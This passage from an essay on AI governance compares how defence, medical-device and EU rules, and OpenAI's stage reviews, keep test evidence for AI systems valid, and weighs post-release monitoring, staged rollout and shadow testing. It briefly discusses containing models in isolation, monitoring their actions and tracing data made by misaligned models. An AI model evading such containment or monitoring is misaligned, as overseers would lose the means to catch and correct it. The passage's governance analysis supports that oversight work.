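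Expiry dates can also become a formality. A busy office may renew its evidence by rerunning the stored test, which an unchanged model is certain to pass. Renewal therefore has to require testing on new data.

### Defence, medical and European rules

American defence testing has traditionally run in sequence. The contractor tests its own product, government engineers run *developmental* tests to see whether it meets its specifications, and military users then run *operational* tests in realistic conditions. This order suits a vehicle whose design is settled by the last stage. But if developers keep retraining a model, the operational testers may receive a different system from the one the engineers approved.

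The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is guidance for government test teams, calls for testers to be involved as early as research and prototyping, and for continued validation of systems in the field. It describes itself as a first release and leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later ones.

The rules for buying software are less specific. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI project and an ordinary software project through the department's planning process for software. They used the documents in force in November 2025, including the central instruction, which dated from October 2020. The process handled modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a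 model and how to manage drift. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but a project office could follow the central instruction faithfully and never decide what would make its test results no longer valid. Lugo and Davis studied the rules rather than real projects, so some offices may have made good arrangements of their own.

US medical device law instead allows certain changes to be approved in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their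 risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each hospital's patients and release the new version only if it reaches a stated sensitivity on recent local records. If the FDA approved the plan, the maker could release that version without a new application, but using the alarm for children would fall outside the plan.

Such plans suit changes that the manufacturer can foresee and makes deliberately. Richard and colleagues list them among the possible models for agents, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour without anyone planning it.

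The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor them after they go on the market. A provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under the American plans. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

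The FDA's change plans deal with changes to the system, while the EU's monitoring duty also covers changes in the world. Neither sets a threshold for an unacceptable decline in performance.

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to setting an expiry date for test evidence. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under those rules to reconsider its safety reports on such models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. However, reconsidering a report is less demanding than repeating the tests behind it.

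### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company focuses on containing models in isolated environments. Once staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

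In effect, approval to use a model covers only one stage of deployment. Evidence that the model is safe to run in isolation doesn't show that employees can safely use it with real files, so somebody has to make a new safety case before the next stage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

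*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for several senior managers to review each case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training should pause automatically. This addresses a NIST participant's question about what happens after an alarm, because training would pause even if nobody were free to respond. The company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that it can undo the effects.

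Reviews between stages can't catch a fault that arises during a stage. Claude Code's lost reasoning and its harmful length limit both came from changes to a product customers were already using, so a company with OpenAI's three stages would need a separate rule for such updates. It also matters whether reviewers ever refuse approval, and OpenAI's rules are too new to have a record of that.

### Whether monitoring puts the risk on users

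Critics object that monitoring finds faults only after they have affected people. A company that expects to correct its product later may also be tempted to test less before release. One participant in NIST's workshops complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even where mistakes have serious consequences. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, since someone may have to read their conversations.

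Monitoring after release can't replace testing beforehand when the harm could be severe and irreversible. A hospital can't make up for failing to test a dosing model by recording overdoses later. The case for monitoring is stronger for rare faults, which tests before release are bad at finding. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of encountering it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 tasks, and few companies can test that many realistic tasks for every version.

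Releasing a system gradually limits the damage from a fault mainly during the time it takes to understand and fix it. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will occur three times on average in 30,000 uses, whether those uses take 45 minutes or three days. But if the system has a million uses a day and finding the cause takes ten days, a full release would expose about 1,000 people to the fault, while a release to 1% of users would expose about ten.

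In *shadow testing*, a new model receives live inputs but nobody sees or acts on its answers, so the team can compare them with what happened. A hospital could run a sepsis model this way for several months at no risk to patients. It would learn how well the model predicts on current data, but not whether nurses would respond to the alarms or start to ignore them.

Use by staff is another intermediate step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small number of employees used a model built for long tasks and found kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Customers never encountered those failures in that model. But employees of an AI company know more than most customers about what can go wrong,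 and they use the model for different work, so their experience doesn't represent everyone else's.

Monitoring also depends on the pre-release testing that critics fear it will replace. Without those test results, a team has no baseline for judging when to raise an alarm. In the garden's case, the team can recognise September's 16% error rate as a decline in performance because it has April's test to compare it with.
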